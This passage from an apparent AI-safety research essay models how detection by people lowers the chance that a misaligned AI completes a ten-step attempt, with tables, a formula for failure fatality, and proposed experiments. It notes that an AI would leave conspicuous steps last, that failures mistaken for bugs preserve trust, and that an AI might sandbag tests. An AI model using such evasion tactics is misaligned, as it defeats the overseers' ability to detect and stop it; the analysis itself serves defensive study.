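The ten-step calculation can include this difference. As before, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and a failure is fatal with probability 0.1, but people now notice some of the failures that aren't fatal. Once they notice one, every further attempt, at that step or a later one, succeeds only half the time, and half the failures are fatal.

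| Share of survivable failures that people notice | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One in ten | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.61 |
| All | 0.43 |

An AI that can't repair anything completes the ten steps with probability 0.35. If people notice everything, the AI that can make repairs does little better, even though it can survive nine out of ten of its early failures taken one at a time. Measuring only whether it got past each failure would greatly overestimate its chance of finishing.

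The damage also depends on when people discover the attempt. With all ten steps still to go, the AI's chance of success falls to 2%, while with two left it is 44%. An AI that could choose the order of its steps would therefore leave the most conspicuous ones until last. These figures assume that people react strongly, and discovery protects them only if they act on it. If attempts after discovery still succeeded 80% of the time and only a fifth of failures were fatal, the AI would have a 61% chance even with all ten steps to go.

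Some failures don't reveal an intention. Staff may mistake a blocked file transfer for an ordinary bug, fix it and keep trusting the system. The important quantity in the table is how often people recognise a failure as part of an attempt.

The closest parallel in the games came during AlphaStar's public testing, when DeepMind ended a round after players identified the program's accounts. AlphaStar lost no units by being discovered, but the discovery changed the conditions of every later game.

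### Estimating the chance that a failure is fatal

Outside games, *f* combines at least three quantities. Let *n* be the chance that people notice a failure and understand it, *u* the chance that a failure is fatal if they don't, and *d* the chance that it is fatal if they do. Then

*f* = (1 − *n*) × *u* + *n* × *d*.

If *n* is 0.5, *u* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9, then *f* is 0.5. Even if better error correction, of the kind that agents show on office tasks, lowered *u* to zero, *f* would still be 0.45. The evidence from games applies mainly to *u*, and only loosely, because a chess opponent sees every lost piece but learns nothing new about the engine's aims.

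Each quantity needs a different test. For *u*, researchers could insert mistakes into an agent's work on long tasks and count how often it still finishes. For *n*, a company could stage harmless attempts inside its own systems without warning the staff who monitor those systems, then record how many attempts the staff notice and how soon. For *d*, researchers could run a simulated attack like AISI's with human defenders, telling them about the first failed step in only half the runs. The difference in completed attacks between the two halves would measure how much discovery reduces the attack's chance of success.

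Investigators could also use records of human conspiracies and computer break-ins to find out how many intruders reached their goal after the victim had detected them. These records leave out attempts that nobody discovered, so they would make *n* look too high. Incidents with AI agents, such as those OpenAI reported in 2026, are still few, but they can show whether similar behaviour gets through by another route after a developer has closed the first one. If it does, *d* is lower than the developer hoped.

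Experiments with human attackers would probably overstate an AI's ability to recover, because a red team can practise against the defences and an AI usually can't. For a safety test, overstating that ability is safer than understating it. A more serious problem is that an AI might deliberately do badly in the test. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a judgement that researchers can measure the abilities of early, very useful AIs well enough despite this, but that judgement doesn't cover arbitrarily powerful ones. Estimates of *n* and *d* would also go out of date as AI systems improved at hiding failures and defenders improved at finding them.
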